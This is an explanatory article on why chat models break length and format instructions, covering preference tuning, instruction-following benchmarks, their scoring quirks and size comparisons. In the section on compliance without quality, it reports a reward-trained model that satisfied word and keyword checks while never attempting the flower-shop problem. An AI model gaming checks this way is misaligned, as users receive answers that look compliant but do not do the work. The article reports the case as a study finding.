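# Model size, preference tuning and obedience to length and format instructions

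## Chat models, preference tuning and instructions about length and format

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Users often tell it how long its answer may be or what format to use, and it often does not follow these instructions. Suppose a shop's program sorts customer reviews by sending each one to a chat model with the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" in one word. For a review that complains of a dead battery, the model returns a cheerful greeting, an explanation of why the customer sounds unhappy, and a bulleted list of the complaints. The model has judged the review correctly, but the program cannot use the reply because it can only process a one-word answer.

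The model may be too small to keep to the limit, or the training that turned it into an assistant may also have taught it to greet, explain and list. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how chat models work and how developers make them.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training chat models, Nathan Lambert says modern models have billions to trillions of parameters. By that standard, a model with up to about 10 billion parameters is small, and models with under 2 billion sometimes behave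 differently from other small models.

The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, explains that a model stops writing when it produces an end token, a special marker that closes the answer, or when it reaches its length limit. Nothing in this procedure fixes the length of an answer beforehand. To keep to fifty words, a model has to make the end token likely at the right moment and count words even though it writes in tokens.

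### The stages of training

Training begins with trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals. Making the model larger does not change this by itself. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two 405-billion-parameter models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. The tuned model, Tülu 3, stops after a two-sentence answer.

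Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers, including where they end. Even a very small model learns this. In a training exercise in the RLHF Book, a base model with 1 billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

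SFT trains a model only on good answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. In the older form of the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the chat model then learns by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

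Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor the trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed collection of answer pairs. For each answer, it compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. It then adjusts the parameters so that the better answer in each pair gains probability relative to the worse one. The adjustment is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A setting chosen in advance controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.

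DPO receives no information about why one answer was preferred. In Lambert's sample pair, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering, while the rejected one refers only vaguely to physics. Both are one sentence long, with 23 words in the preferred answer and 19 in the rejected one. A model trained on this pair can learn to be precise, and perhaps to write a little more, but not to respect a one-sentence limit, because neither answer breaks it.

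Preference data also reflects the tastes of the people who provide it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT wrote a paragraph about the many factors that make the outcome impossible to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A related and better-known side effect is length bias, the tendency of raters and reward models to favour longer answers regardless of quality. According to Lambert, the preference stage of the Tülu 3 recipe substantially raised the model's "chattiness". But this effect depends on the data. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe adjusting the lengths of answers in their preference data to encourage concise replies.

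The newest of the standard stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks each answer, and the model receives a reward only if the answer passes. Mathematics was an obvious first use, but a program can also count words, so RLVR can reward compliance with length instructions directly, without relying on a rater's preferences. Ettinger and colleagues applied RLVR directly to a base model, using precise instructions among other subjects.

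Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model trained on, uses the same sequence on the 7-billion-parameter model. In some 2026 recipes, developers also train several specialist models and then teach their skills to a single model. In all of these recipes, an aligned chat model is one that has been through at least SFT and preference tuning.

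### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a stated requirement on an answer's length or form. The main kinds fail in different ways.

| Kind | Example | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | "at most 50 words" | Running on |
| Lower limit | "more than 400 words" | Stopping early |
| Exact length | "exactly three sentences" | One sentence too many or too few |
| Required structure | "reply in JSON" (a data format that programs read) | A missing bracket, or chat around the data |
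| Required or forbidden words | "mention AI at least 3 times" | An omission, or a single slip |
| Output nothing else | "only the word positive or negative" | Any greeting or explanation |

Most of these instructions can be checked automatically. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of instruction that a program can verify and wrote around 500 prompts with them. Their test, IFEval, is still widely used. Researchers disagree on how to group the types. *SEIF* (2026), which describes a training method, groups length with layout, while *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) gives length its own category.

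The grouping matters because the different kinds of instruction make different demands on a model. A model can include a required word anywhere in its answer, but it has to avoid a forbidden word at every token. A total word count depends on the whole answer, so *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of models that can reason before they answer, classes it as a planning task. The study classes JSON format as neutral because switching the reasoning on or off had no stable effect on it.

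Changing one word can change the type of rule. For example, the templates in *ConInstruct* (2025) ask for a keyword "at least", "at most" or "exactly" a given number of times. Wording can also affect compliance when the rule stays the same. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) kept the model, the task and the checking program fixed, rephrased only the constraint, and found that compliance changed.

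Above all, compliance with upper and lower length limits needs to be measured separately. A long-winded model will meet many lower limits by accident and break upper ones, and a terse model will do the reverse. Averaging the results for both kinds of limit can make the two models look equally obedient.

### Default length and compliance

Default length is the length of a model's answers when the request doesn't specify one. Compliance means meeting a constraint stated in the request, and the violation rate is the share of answers that break a stated limit. People who call a model "too wordy" may mean that its default answers are long or that it exceeds stated limits.

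In the shop's case, a model's usual answer length may not show whether it will obey a length limit. Suppose that one model answers an open question about the battery review with four hundred words under six headings, but replies "negative" when the program asks for one word. It is talkative but obedient. Suppose that another model seldom writes more than a sentence, and replies "This review is negative." to the same one-word instruction. That reply is short, but it is three words over the limit, and a program that accepts only one word will reject it along with the greeting and the list. An obedient answer can also be wrong, as when a model answers "positive" to the complaint about the battery.

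Much of the evidence on preference tuning concerns only default length. The Olmo 3 Instruct models, for instance, had training meant to produce shorter, more direct replies. A shorter default makes a generous upper limit easier to meet by chance, but it does not show whether the model will stop at fifty words when asked. Similarly, a longer default after DPO does not prove that the model has become less obedient.

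### Two early findings

The idea that small models cannot learn to follow instructions comes partly from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The Google team rewrote existing datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering as instructions, then fine-tuned models on the mixture and called the result FLAN. They tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, and tested each on kinds of task left out of the tuning. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance but made the three smaller ones worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tasks used in tuning might fill a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

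In contrast to FLAN, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reported later in 2021 that much the same kind of tuning improved models as small as 3 billion parameters. It suggested that the results might differ because its models were designed and pretrained differently and its prompts were more varied. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned five sizes of the T5 model on up to 1,873 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks rose as the number of tuning tasks grew into the hundreds, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. These results show that tuning does not always harm small models, but they do not explain why it did in the FLAN experiment, because the later models shared a design that FLAN's did not. The FLAN comparison also measured success at unseen tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can keep to fifty words.

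In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. The tuned models also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or less, though the main figures for this combine results from all model sizes. They still did worse when a request combined several constraints or asked for a summary in a set number of sentences.

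This result compares a small tuned model with an untuned one a hundred times larger. It shows that the extra size did not make up for the missing training, but not whether size helps once both models are tuned. The comparison is also less relevant now, because people no longer choose between a small tuned model and a large base model for chat, and base training can now include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately added such data to the later part of Olmo 3's base training. Later work is a better guide to current models than either finding.

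### Three possible explanations

Wei and colleagues' guess about capacity is still one possible explanation for disobedience. A small model may be unable to keep count while composing a sensible answer. If so, larger models with the same tuning should obey better, and extra training on limits should help small models only a little.

Another explanation is that models disobey these instructions because of habits learned in training. If raters rewarded greetings, explanations and bulleted lists for long enough, the model may produce them even when told not to. If so, a large model could have these habits as strongly as a small one, and changing the preference data should change obedience even if model size stays the same. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests for such habits with instructions that go against the conventions a model has learned.

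The remaining possibility is that the training data contain too few examples with limits in them. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on a full set of examples with training on smaller, selected subsets. Selection improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full set still scored higher on IFEval, which suggests that obedience depends more on the range of examples than on their quality. This support is indirect, because the study did not separately vary the number of examples with limits. Developers have already added many such examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 137,000 examples of precise instruction-following among the 2.1 million in Olmo 3's SFT data, or roughly one in fifteen. InstructGPT's entire SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. If a shortage of examples caused the problem, small models with this newer training should obey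 much better than older models of the same size.

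## How tests score obedience to length and format instructions

Researchers who compare a small model with a large one, or a model before and after DPO, need a rule for deciding whether an answer followed the instructions. Most take the rule from a published test. These tests count different things as failures, so a wordy model can look obedient on one and disobedient on another.

### IFEval

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts asks for an ordinary piece of writing, such as an essay or an email, and adds one to three constraints from a list of 25 kinds. Four of the 25 concern length. Three set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and the fourth sets both the number of paragraphs and the first word of one of them. The others cover keywords, layout, capital letters, punctuation, the language of the answer, and how it begins or ends. To check a word limit, a program counts the words in the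 answer and compares the total with the limit.

Zhou and colleagues first attached constraints to requests at random, which can produce illogical prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words. They used a language model to find and remove such prompts and to reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The rewording makes a model less likely to pass only because it recognises a particular phrasing.

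A program gives the same result every time, but it can only check constraints that have an exact definition. A person or a judge model has to grade an instruction like "write with a funny tone". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, had three judge models grade the same answers. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

IFEval scores a model in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints it met. For example, a test might have three prompts. The first asks for a blog post of at most 300 words, with a title and no commas. The second asks for a list in JSON, and the third asks for two paragraphs in lowercase letters. If the model writes 340 words for the blog post and gets everything else right,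 its prompt-level accuracy is 67% (two of three prompts) and its instruction-level accuracy is 83% (five of six constraints).

Prompt-level accuracy falls as prompts carry more constraints, even if the model handles each constraint just as well. If a model meets 83% of constraints and its failures are independent of one another, it will pass only 57% of prompts with three constraints (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83). In practice the drop is a little smaller. Xu and colleagues found that models beat this kind of prediction by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute this to failures clustering in tasks where every constraint is hard to meet.

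### Strict and loose scoring

Both kinds of accuracy have a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the program on the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it sometimes fails an answer that most people would accept. For example, a prompt may require an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the answer fails because the asterisks that mark bold text are not part of the required ending.

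Loose scoring allows for this by testing eight versions of each answer. One is the original, and the other seven are made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The answer passes if any version passes.

Loose scoring removes the first line to discard openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but a program that reads the output can't always do the same. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer that starts this way and continues with correct JSON. The answer fails under strict scoring and passes under loose scoring, but a program expecting JSON would stop with an error at the word "Sure".

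Loose scoring can also pass an answer that exceeds a word limit, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the limit is 50 words, and the model writes a 12-word greeting on the first line and a 45-word summary below it. The whole answer has 57 words, but the version without its first line has 45 and passes. Loose scoring doesn't help answers that are too short, because removing lines can't bring an answer up to a minimum length. It therefore favours long-winded models. It is also a poor test of whether preference tuning has taught a model to add greetings and explanations, because it deletes some of them before checking.

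IFEval gives every model four scores, by prompt and by instruction, each under strict and loose scoring. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 77% by prompt and 84% by instruction under strict scoring, and 79% and 85% under loose scoring. Researchers report different scores. *Thinking Intervention* uses only strict prompt-level accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81%. Unlabeled IFEval scores can therefore differ by several points even when the models are equally obedient.

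The overall score can also hide a weakness with length. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with SFT and DPO. It scored 81% on IFEval overall and 94% on layout, but only 69% on length.

Even the separate figure for length can overstate obedience, because some limits are so generous that almost any answer meets them. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer is about ten words long, so the program counts it as obedient, but a model that wasn't given the limit would probably have passed too.

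### IFBench and overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues built a second test, IFBench, to find out whether models that do well on IFEval can also follow constraints they were not trained on. Its 300 prompts combine requests from real users' conversations with 58 new kinds of constraint. Some of the constraints resemble everyday instructions, such as keeping the word count between two limits, or choosing one of several options without explanation, which is close to what the shop's program needs. Others are deliberately awkward, such as writing two statements for every question or using only words whose length is a prime number. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

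In 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned to satisfy its particular constraints but not constraints in general.

The gap alone does not prove this, since many of IFBench's constraints are simply harder. Other evidence is more direct. Some developers had trained their models on IFEval's own list of constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes doing so. In their own training runs, the number of IFEval constraints a model practised affected its IFEval score more than its IFBench score. The model also did worse when the practice prompts used different values from the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences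 in practice and 1 to 20 in the test, than when the ranges matched. This should not have happened if the model had learned to count sentences.

Overfitting makes IFEval scores especially hard to interpret for very small models. *IronLLM* (2026) compares a compact model for use on devices with several others of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. With reasoning switched off, the models under 1 billion parameters scored from 45% to 76% on IFEval, but all of them scored between 15% and 18% on IFBench. MiniCPM5-1B scored lower than IronLLM-0.6B on IFEval, at 70% against 76%, but much higher on IFBench, at 32% against 18%.

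By late 2026, IFEval had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Xu and colleagues describe frontier models as near perfect on it. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the top open model in June with 95%.

IFBench scores have also risen quickly. Ai2 (2026), which created the test, reported in May that Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, while GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of those Claude models, Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broad index of AI ability, so a strong model can have a modest IFBench score. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, removed IFBench from it because the test no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The company still runs the test, and in late November its *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%.

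It is not clear how much of this rise reflects better obedience in general, because IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025 and developers can train on them, as they did on IFEval's. In *ComplexIF*, Xu and colleagues took 54 of the 58 constraints and placed one to three of them in conversations with 4 to 10 user messages. They kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints at least once in eight tries, so none of the tasks was impossible. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, while Ai2 reports a score of 77.1% for it on IFBench. The two tests also differ in their mix of constraints and in the setting, so overfitting cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that a high IFBench score does not guarantee obedience in a longer conversation.

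### Violation rates and graded scores

IFEval and IFBench record each constraint as either met or broken, and a violation rate does the same. It is the right figure for someone whose form rejects anything over fifty words, but it doesn't measure how far an answer misses the limit. Under a fifty-word limit, a model that always writes 55 words and a model that always writes 400 both have a violation rate of 100%. If further training cut the second model's answers to 60 words, its violation rate would still be 100%.

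A graded score does register this kind of improvement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, combined 360 requests with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This produced 10,800 prompts in English and Chinese. The scoring starts from the length deviation (LD), which expresses the miss as a proportion of the target:

LD = (output length − target length) / target length

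An answer that is 10% too long has a deviation of 0.1, and an answer that is 10% too short has a deviation of −0.1. These would cancel out in an average, and a few extremely long answers could distort it. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a score between 0 and 100. When the instruction sets an exact target, the formulas are:

- too short: score = 100 × e^(5 × LD)
- on target or too long: score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD)

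Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. For a target of 64 words, the formulas give these results:

| Words in the answer | Length deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.50 | 8 |
| 58 | −0.09 | 63 |
| 64 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 0.09 | 83 |
| 96 | 0.50 | 37 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 14 |

When the target is 64 words, a 96-word answer scores more than four times as much as a 32-word answer, although both miss by 32 words. An answer twice the requested length scores the same as one that is 40% too short.

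Zhang and colleagues chose this leniency because surplus text "can be deleted". That is reasonable for an essay that somebody will edit, but much less so when a program reads the answer or when the test is meant to find out whether a model writes too much. Comparisons based on this score favour a wordy model over a terse one that misses its targets by the same proportion. Near misses also score well. An answer of 70 words gets 83 points despite breaking the instruction, so a model can have both a high average score and a high violation rate.

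Upper and lower limits have separate scoring rules, and their results are easy to misread. A model that ignores every length instruction and always writes 300 words will still obey half of LIFEBench's upper limits (those of 512 words or more) and half of its lower limits (those of 256 words or fewer). Models are much less likely to meet exact targets by chance, which helps explain why most of the 26 models in the study scored above 90 on upper limits but below 60 on exact targets.

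### Errors in measurement

Two teams can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, for example because they count words differently. A program that splits text at spaces counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, while a program that counts unbroken runs of letters finds four. If an answer containing this phrase has 50 words by the first method, it has 53 by the second and breaks a 50-word limit. One of IFBench's constraints addresses this problem by specifying to the model that words are "split by whitespace". Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so LIFEBench counts characters in Chinese, and its Chinese and English targets require different amounts of text.

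The prompts and checking programs also contain mistakes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) corrects a small number of faulty IFEval prompts. One required the letter "o" at least six times, but its program passed only answers with fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

Xu and colleagues left out an IFBench constraint on nested bullet points, partly because its checking program fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even if the asterisk is there for bold text. This kind of error affects some models more than others. If preference tuning has led a model to use bold text often, the program will fail many of its answers even when they follow the instruction.

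Programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer have a similar weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, reports that they err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Word counters do a different job, but the finding is a good reason to read a sample of the failures before blaming the model.

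Models that reason before they answer create another difficulty, because the tester has to decide whether the reasoning counts as part of the answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a version of IFEval that checks both the reasoning and the answer by default. If the instruction forbids commas, a model fails if its reasoning contains one, even if its answer doesn't. The paper rescored two models on their final answers alone and warned against comparing the results with earlier scores that included the reasoning.

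Reasoning also uses tokens, and testers normally cap how many a model may produce. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* advises raising the cap significantly for reasoning models, but a model can still run out of tokens under a high cap. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and always took the most probable next token, the model fell into loops and used its whole budget of about 32,000 tokens on 73% of tasks. With the model's recommended sampling settings, this happened on only 2%. Xu and colleagues count a truncated or empty answer as a failure, so poor settings would have made the model look very disobedient.

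A low cap on output length can also make a model look better than it is. If the tester stops every answer after 500 tokens, a model that would have written more will appear to obey a 600-word limit. The same cap can cut off the closing bracket of a long JSON answer, so the test fails an answer that would otherwise have passed.

The layout of the prompt also affects scores. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If a tester uses the wrong template or leaves it out, the model may continue the text, as a base model would, and fail to stop where it should. The test can then count a setup error as disobedience. Base models have no chat template, so Pyatkin and colleagues gave no scores for them before training. This makes it hard to measure how much of a model's obedience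 comes from SFT and how much it already had.

Some of the difference between two scores is due to chance. For a pass rate p on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Xu and colleagues put it at 5.6 points for a score near 45% on IFBench's 300 prompts. For a score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts, the formula gives 3.4 points. A lead of two or three points on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that one model is more obedient than another. Individual results can also change when a test is repeated. In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran Gemini 1.5 Pro three times on the same sample of IFEval prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, and results differed between runs on 14% of the prompts.

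### Compliance without quality

A model can also pass these tests with a useless answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained with rewards for meeting constraints. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold and never attempted the problem, which a program that only counts words, keywords and highlights cannot detect.

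To see how common the problem was, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each answer dealt with the remaining request. After the training, the model met more constraints, but its answers received lower ratings. GPT-4.1 did not see the constraints, so part of the drop may be an unavoidable result of obeying them. A recipe that never repeats a word, for example, will usually be worse. The flower-shop answer, however, could have met its constraints without being worse. A study that reports only compliance would count both answers as successes.

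## Comparisons of released models: does size predict obedience?

If small models break length limits because they lack capacity, larger models from the same family should break fewer. Several research groups have tested families of different-sized models on length and format instructions. In their results, larger models tend to be better at writing an exact number of words and at meeting several constraints at once, but they are not reliably better at staying under a word limit. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model broke far fewer limits than GPT-4 Turbo.

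### Exact lengths

Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models on LIFEBench, including four pairs in which one model is a larger version of the other. This table gives the pairs' scores out of 100, with the smaller model's score first in each cell.

| Pair | Exact length | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 38.1, 42.4 | 82.3, 88.8 | 71.8, 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 37.3, 50.6 | 97.6, 93.8 | 71.0, 84.2 |
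| Qwen3, 32B and 235B | 57.6, 52.1 | 97.2, 95.6 | 87.4, 90.3 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 51.9, 49.1 | 90.3, 97.0 | 74.0, 72.6 |

B stands for billions of parameters. OpenAI has not published sizes for its two models, but it sells GPT-4o mini as the smaller one. The Qwen3 scores are for the models with reasoning switched off. The paper's table of these results wrongly lists the 70B Llama as 8B and the 72B Qwen2.5 as 7B, although the model names in the same rows are correct.

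A roughly tenfold increase in size added 13 points to Qwen2.5's average score for exact lengths but only 4 to Llama 3.1's. These averages cover targets from 16 to 8,192 words. Both Llamas score below 12 on every target of 2,048 words or more, which narrows the gap between their averages. Size helps considerably with exact targets of 128 words or fewer, where the larger Llama averages 61 and the smaller one 50, and the larger Qwen2.5 averages 63 and the smaller one 42. At 512 words, however, the smaller model of each pair scores 5 to 7 points higher.

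Much of the small Llama's difficulty is with Chinese, the language of half the prompts. When asked for exactly 16 Chinese characters, it wrote answers that were 282% too long on average, or about 61 characters. Its average error on this target was 146% across both languages, so its average error in English can't have been much more than 10%. The larger Llama wrote 87% too much in Chinese and 3% too much in English. The difference between the two sizes is therefore much smaller in English than in their overall scores.

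Across families, the seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all scored between 26 and 39 on exact lengths, while the larger open models all scored between 42 and 58. Among the larger models, more parameters brought no clear benefit. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 54.3, below Qwen3 at 32 billion. Size may not fully explain the gap between the small and larger models, because the small models were older on average and three of them had extra training for writing long texts.

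Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is close to the shop's problem. Models had to label a review, email, tweet or news item in exactly two, four or eight words. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98 or more at each length. DeepSeek-R1, another 671-billion-parameter model, didn't score above 60 at any length, and neither did the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

### Upper limits

On LIFEBench's upper limits, the smaller Qwen2.5 model scores 97.6 and the larger one 93.8. Most of the gap comes from limits between 128 and 512 words. At 512 words, the smaller model scores 97.6 and the larger one 81.1, but at 16 words their scores are almost the same, at 87.3 and 86.2.

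The smaller Qwen2.5 may have this lead partly because it tends to write less. When the target was exactly 64 words, it fell short by 31% in English and 39% in Chinese, while the larger model fell short by 15% and 12%. At exactly 512 words, both wrote about a quarter too much in English, but in Chinese the smaller model was only 9% over and the larger one 23%. Writing less lowers a model's score on exact targets but helps it stay within upper limits, so the result for upper limits doesn't show that the smaller model is better at adjusting its length to the number in the instruction.

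The Llama pair shows the opposite pattern under tight limits. The smaller model scores 53 and the larger one 71 with a 16-word limit, and they score 64 and 83 with a 64-word limit. At 512 words the smaller model is ahead, by 96 to 91. The larger model's average excess under the 16-word limit was 465%. Given its score of 71, a minority of its answers must have been extremely long.

A test in English gave different results for Llama. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) added word limits to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests that researchers use to compare chat models. They removed three requests that already specified a length and called the resulting 802-request test AlpacaEval-LI, for "length-instructed".

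They set a separate limit for each request, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) when nobody asked them to be brief. If the three answered a question in 120, 180 and 210 words, the test prompt would begin by asking for an answer of 120 words or less. A good answer can meet each limit, since one of the models already has without trying. The method also avoids over-generous limits like some of IFEval's.

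Yuan and colleagues measured how often answers exceeded the length limit. They also had a judge model compare each answer with the short answer whose length had set the limit. Any answer over the limit automatically lost.

Llama 3 8B Instruct broke 7.0% of the limits and Llama 3 70B Instruct broke 10.2%. Mistral Large broke 17.6%, Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, GPT-4o 39.0%, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo 49.3%. The difference between the two Llama models is only just larger than chance would produce with 802 prompts. It disappeared in a second test of the same kind, built from the MT-Bench collection, where the two broke 20.0% and 20.3% of the limits and GPT-4 Turbo broke 44.2%.

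These results make it unlikely that models disobey mainly because they lack capacity. If an 8-billion-parameter model can keep to the word limit 93% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo must have had the capacity to do so too. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit most often when it was above 200 words, so very tight limits were not the main problem.

However, the 8B model's answers were worse, winning 22.5% of the comparisons, against 38.5% for the 70B model and 29.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Only answers within the limit could win, so dividing each model's win rate by its compliance rate roughly measures the quality of its compliant answers. By this measure, the 8B model won 24% of the comparisons in which it obeyed the limit, the 70B model 43% and GPT-4 Turbo 58%. GPT-4 Turbo's figure could be too high, because the requests on which it obeyed may have been easier than the rest. Even so, the models' order for quality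 is the reverse of their order for obedience.

AlpacaEval-LI only tests whether a model can keep an ordinary answer slightly shorter than usual. The tested models' answers averaged between 145 and 187 words, far longer than LIFEBench's 16-word limit or a one-word reply to a shop's program. Some models could also have complied partly because their answers are short by default.

### Default length

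Size does not predict default length either. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. The prompts are 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages with little or no content, such as "42" or a row of punctuation marks.

For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's excess length on that prompt is the number of extra characters it produces:

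excess length = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

If a user asks for the command that counts the lines in a file, the shortest sufficient answer, used as the reference, has 14 characters. A 173-character reply that gives the command and explains it has an excess of 159 characters. An answer shorter than the reference has an excess of zero. For an overall figure, Borisov and colleagues average the median excesses of the three groups of prompts. Medians keep a few extremely long answers from dominating the result.

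Llama 3.1 8B averages 316 extra characters and Llama 3.3 70B averages 313. The margin of error on each figure is about 45, so the two are indistinguishable. In other families the order varies:

- GPT-4.1 mini (76) is terser than GPT-4.1 (168), with the still smaller GPT-4.1 nano between them (105).
- GPT-5 (101) is terser than both GPT-5 mini (251) and GPT-5 nano (175).
- Claude Opus 4.5 (97) is far terser than Sonnet 4.5 (285) and Haiku 4.5 (333), the smaller models in that family.
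- Qwen3 is wordier at 32 billion parameters (725) than at 14 billion (558).

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the tersest model, with 23 extra characters. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation across 57 models (a correlation of 0.21). Borisov and colleagues conclude that wordiness is not an inevitable result of scale and depends instead on how developers train a model to behave as an assistant. The wide spread in wordiness among models of similar ability supports the first claim. The second is plausible, but they did not test it by varying how a model was trained.

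They did not check whether the answers were correct either, reasoning that almost any chat model can answer such easy questions. A model that gave short, wrong answers would therefore score well.

YapBench does not measure compliance. GPT-4 Turbo has a lower excess (253) than Llama 3.1 8B (316), yet it broke about half of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI, while Llama 3 8B broke 7%. The comparison is loose because the model versions and prompts differ between the two tests, but it suggests that a model can be wordy by default and still shorten its answers when asked, like the talkative but obedient model in the shop's example.

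### Several constraints at once

Size makes a bigger difference when a prompt has several constraints. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,200 prompts at four levels of difficulty. At the first level, a prompt has one or two constraints of a single type. At the fourth, it has four to eight, which together cover content, format, language and length. A program checks every constraint.

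The average share of prompts that a model got right fell from 80.8% at the first level to 36.8% at the fourth. Much of this fall occurs because a model must meet more constraints to get a prompt right, as with IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. If prompts average 1.5 constraints at the first level and six at the fourth (the midpoints of their ranges), and failures are independent, a model that passes 80.8% at the first level should pass about 43% at the fourth. The observed figure is somewhat lower, so combining constraints may make each one a little harder to meet.

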